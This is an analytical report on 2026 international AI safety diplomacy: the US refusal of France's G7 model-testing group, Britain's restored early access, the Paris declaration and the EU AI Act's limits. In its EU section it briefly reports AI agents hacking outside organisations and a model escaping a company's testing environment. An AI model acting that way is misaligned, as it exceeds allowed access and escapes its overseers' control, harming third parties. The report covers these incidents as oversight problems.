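On 11 October, nine days before the G7 videoconference, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a softer American position on international AI safety work. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, and the reports give no American explanation. Butcher adds that the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Narayan had privately lobbied for it.

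Washington restored British officials' access to unreleased American models just before it turned France down. This is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the access explanation, in which the US government was determined to keep foreign officials away from those models. As far as anyone has reported, Washington also did not demand that Britain first drop its interest in regulation. Narayan was about to say in a speech that the leading labs could not be left to regulate themselves, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to pursue common international safety standards.

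The reversal might also have been a smaller change than it sounded. If American agencies had finished testing the September models by then, sharing them with Britain was the next step in the policy the official had described, and the request that France wait may also have been sincere. But Butcher's account concerns access to unreleased models in general, which fits a change of policy better than the completion of tests on particular models.

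Neither possibility is consistent with Washington objecting to all foreign testing. The remaining possibility is that it was willing to share models with one ally at a time but not with a group.

### One ally at a time?

Dealing with a single ally gives the American government more control. It can set the terms, end the arrangement without a meeting of seven countries, and make a good guess at the source of a leak. If it gave the same secret to six other governments and the EU, it would struggle to identify who leaked it, and cutting them all off would be a much bigger diplomatic step. The trusted partners scheme would have worked similarly, with Washington admitting countries or companies separately.

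Trump's language also fits this explanation. In its report on the reversal, the Russian newspaper Kommersant recalled that he had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. A G7 group is closer to what he presumably meant than AISI, which belongs to one national government. However, Kommersant does not connect the remark with the French plan.

Britain may have been a special case, in which case its treatment is weak evidence of a general American preference. AISI dates from 2023 and has tested many models, including an early version of Mythos in April 2026. According to Stan, Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. American companies know its staff and benefit from its tests. The administration only had to withdraw a request to restore AISI's access, because the voluntary agreements with the companies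 were already in place. The French group had no staff, track record or agreements, so the Americans could have refused it for those reasons without having any view on international groups in general.

The EU's place at G7 meetings could have been another obstacle. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against some of the companies whose models the group would have discussed. An American official might have hesitated to give confidential test results to a regulator, even if he or she had no such concern about a French or Japanese testing institute. France could perhaps have limited the group to technical institutes, but its conclusions had not settled who would belong.

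Restoring the AI Security Institute's access also meant that information about unreleased American models could reach France. The institute says that part of its work is informing policymakers in allied governments about new capabilities and risks. Its agreements with companies may stop it from sharing details, but it could probably give France a general warning. If Washington's main aim was to keep all knowledge of unreleased models from the other G7 countries, restoring British access worked against that aim.

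The dispute over access only partly applies to security incidents, because governments can discuss these without handing over a model. But they need information to do so, and that information was also accumulating in Washington. On 9 October, Trump's new task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A G7 group would have put pressure on the United States to share these reports, and the administration could have had reasons to resist even if it had no objection to foreign testers.

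There is no report that France asked before the October meeting for INESIA, its own evaluation institute, to see the same models as AISI on the same terms. Such a request would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. If Washington had agreed, its objection would have been to the group, and if it had refused, Britain's position would look like an exception.

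## What did France and its partners do after the refusal?

France responded to the American refusal by publishing presidency conclusions after the videoconference on 20 October. The other six G7 countries could instead have signed a statement without the United States, or asked all seven members to approve a text that recorded the American disagreement. France could also have said nothing and tried again later.

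The six G7 countries other than the United States could have started work on the high-level group themselves, and a joint statement would have been the clearest show of support for it. But most of the models they wanted to assess were American, so the group would have lacked the member with the most to report. The other five countries would also have had to side publicly with France against Washington. Britain had a particular reason to hesitate, because news that it could again test unreleased American models had come only nine days before the meeting.

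The G7 has put an American disagreement in writing before. At the Taormina summit in Italy in May 2017, the leaders wrote that the United States could not join the consensus because it was reviewing its policies on climate change and the Paris Agreement, and that the other six reaffirmed their commitment to the agreement. That text made clear who supported what, which is hard to tell from France's conclusions. However, the Americans had to approve the 2017 wording, and in 2026, by Le Hénanff's account, they were unwilling to issue a joint statement with the other six.

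Five days after the Taormina summit, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, so the summit is not an encouraging precedent for a country Washington has asked to wait.

Le Hénanff did not explain in her reported remarks why France chose conclusions, but they had practical advantages. France needed nobody's signature, so it could publish quickly, and 春夏冬 notes that Japan's communications ministry released the results of the meeting the next day. They also kept the high-level group in writing as an option without forcing Japan or Italy to choose between France and the United States. But the conclusions bind nobody, so the next G7 chair is free to ignore them.

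### The December talks and the change of presidency

Le Hénanff told the senators that France naturally regretted the outcome but was still moving forward "as Europeans", according to Κουνέλη. She also proposed reopening the talks in December.

There is no report of a G7 meeting or text on AI safety in the first days of that month, though officials may have talked without announcing it. France was still using its presidency for other AI work. On 4 December the French competition authority published a notice about a G7 summit on competition in the inputs AI depends on (Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That summit did not replace the talks Le Hénanff wanted, because competition authorities look at whether a few firms control a market.

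December was also an awkward month to ask. Stan reported that the United States was due to host the G20 leaders in Miami that month. American officials would have found it hard to argue against new AI oversight bodies there while helping France create a testing group in the G7.

France hands the G7 presidency to the United States at the end of December. It can still raise the plan next year as an ordinary member, and American officials could revive the plan if they conclude from their own evaluation that they need it. If they don't, the next sympathetic chair is likely to be Britain, which takes over in 2028 under the usual rotation.

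### The Paris declaration

France sought support elsewhere before December. On 9 November, five days after the Senate hearing, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video, and published a declaration on AI safety and security.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first signatories, with the text still open to new endorsements. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Four of the seven G7 countries had therefore signed a text without the United States, though not in the G7's name.

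The declaration's signatories repeated the argument from France's October conclusions that frontier models cross borders and so create global risks. They also took up both halves of the French plan:

- On evaluation, they promised a common framework, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their tests in a standard format and build a public repository. The repository could include testing tools and the results of stress tests.
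- On incidents, they supported rapid alert systems and recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and cases where people lose control of an AI system.

On paper this is more specific than the October conclusions, especially about publishing results. But the signatories only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", and did not create anything like the high-level group. Even governments that wanted to cooperate had not settled what such a body would do, which gives some support to the White House's complaint that the French plan was poorly defined. France could, however, get agreement on a general purpose when the Americans did not have to approve the text.

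Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, although the United States did not sign. The US government was evidently still willing to talk about AI safety with France. Bessent's department is also one of the three agencies that Trump put in charge of building the American testing framework.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. The companies' support matters because they control access to the models. Frontier developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. They also promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That wording probably allows an American company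 to keep giving its own government access first.

### Can Europe test the models itself?

The European Union has legal powers that the G7 lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026: *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Under the Act, those measures can go as far as withdrawing a model from the European market.

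The Commission used these powers within weeks. In August it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported.

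That investigation made it clear that the AI Act has a weakness, because it is uncertain whether the law covers a model that escapes from a company's testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to examine such a model yet, even if the model has already broken into someone's computers. The exclusion also makes it doubtful that the Commission can insist on testing a model before release.

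In early September, Virkkunen told Axios (*EU tech chief*) that the EU was preparing a framework for testing before deployment and for "trusted partner" access. She added that "we are continuing to discuss also under G7" how to approach the subject. So Virkkunen had expected to develop the Commission's plan partly with the G7, and it was not simply a response to the American refusal.

France also has its own institute, INESIA, which the government created in early 2025 by linking existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without setting up a new legal entity. Its staff can test any model they have access to, but they have no reported right to demand access. The French developer Mistral AI may be easier to persuade than an American company.

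| European route | What it offers | Access before release? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act document requests | Developers' own records | No, only documents |
| AI Act evaluations | Tests by the Commission | No clear right |
| Virkkunen's planned framework | Testing before deployment and trusted partner access | Possibly, once it exists |
| INESIA | Tests by French public bodies | Only if a developer agrees |
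| Paris declaration | Developers' support for independent testing | Only where a developer considers it appropriate |

None of these guaranteed a European government access to an American model before its public release. Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. That would come closest to the access American testers have, but the developers with the most advanced models are mostly in the United States, where the EU cannot send inspectors without permission.

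The EU has had to negotiate. The Commission's July cybersecurity plan for AI offered mostly recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The Commission's power to restrict sales gives it leverage, since few companies want to lose the European market. But restricting a model that European hospitals and banks need to defend themselves would hurt Europe too.

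Martino Lena points out that developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification that makes these choices visible. Without something like it, even a Commission with full access could repeat a company's tests correctly and still miss a danger that the company had decided not to look for.

The Commission's powers are also a poor replacement for the incident sharing that France wanted. The Commission collects information to enforce EU law, and under the Act it may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU only if they have an agreement with it on how to protect that material. Britain, Canada and Japan would each need such an agreement before they could rely on the Commission's warnings.

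### Where the other G7 members stood

Britain has better access to unreleased models than the EU, so moving forward "as Europeans" would work better if it included the British. The idea already had political support. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported. That was more than a month before France published its conclusions, so the American refusal was not the only reason the countries were drawing together.

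Britain had its own plans for a wider group of countries. On the day of the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that the government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave more detail in a statement from his office on 30 November, calling on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He also proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of the technology.

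Disclosure of incidents and independent checks are close to what France had asked of the G7. The British plan would reach more countries, including China, but the United States also belongs to the G20 and could refuse again. Burnham may have a better chance than Le Hénanff if he asks governments to accept principles and leaves the testing to national institutes. Britain could also do as France did in November and invite whoever is willing to sign a compact, although that would again leave out the United States, which oversees most of the leading developers.

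Canada signed the Paris declaration on the first day, which fits its minister's earlier interest in a board to test models before release. Japan had joined by the following day, and the signatories credited Japan's Hiroshima process with helping to lay the groundwork.

Germany and Italy were not on the list published on 10 November. They may have preferred to act through the EU, and because the text was still open, their absence that day does not show that they opposed it. The German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn did sign. Neither government is known to have commented publicly on the American refusal, so it would be wrong to assume that all six partners supported France equally.

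### Criticism and defence of the American position

Few published arguments address the refusal itself, and most commentary concerns American AI policy in general. Gold argued in September that the White House was isolated in dismissing AI safety. The Paris declaration on safety partly supports her view, because nine governments and several American companies soon signed it and the US government did not. But she wrote before the refusal became public, and most G20 members did not sign the declaration either.

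Some Europeans thought the American position would not last. In July, as the deadline for the US testing framework approached, people who had designed the European and British approaches told Axios that whatever Washington decided would be just the start (Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026)). Virkkunen said in September that the two sides often ended up addressing the same concerns, the Americans through court cases and state laws. On her view, the refusal would be a disagreement about method. But she was speaking about regulation, and similar domestic rules do not require governments to share their test results with each other.

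Elon Musk also defended the general American position at the G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina. When Kratsios asked him what foreign governments should and should not do, Musk said that new technology needs an environment "relatively free of regulation", where new things are legal by default, and that the EU did the opposite. This is a serious argument against making companies get approval for each model, but a weaker one against the French group, which would not have had the power to require approval.

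France's alternative, the Paris declaration, also drew criticism. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said it was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on acceptable risk. A country could sign it without ever having to say that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

France did not sign a 21 September appeal in which leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, the French-led declaration cited a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the same appeal, as part of the groundwork for its own commitments.
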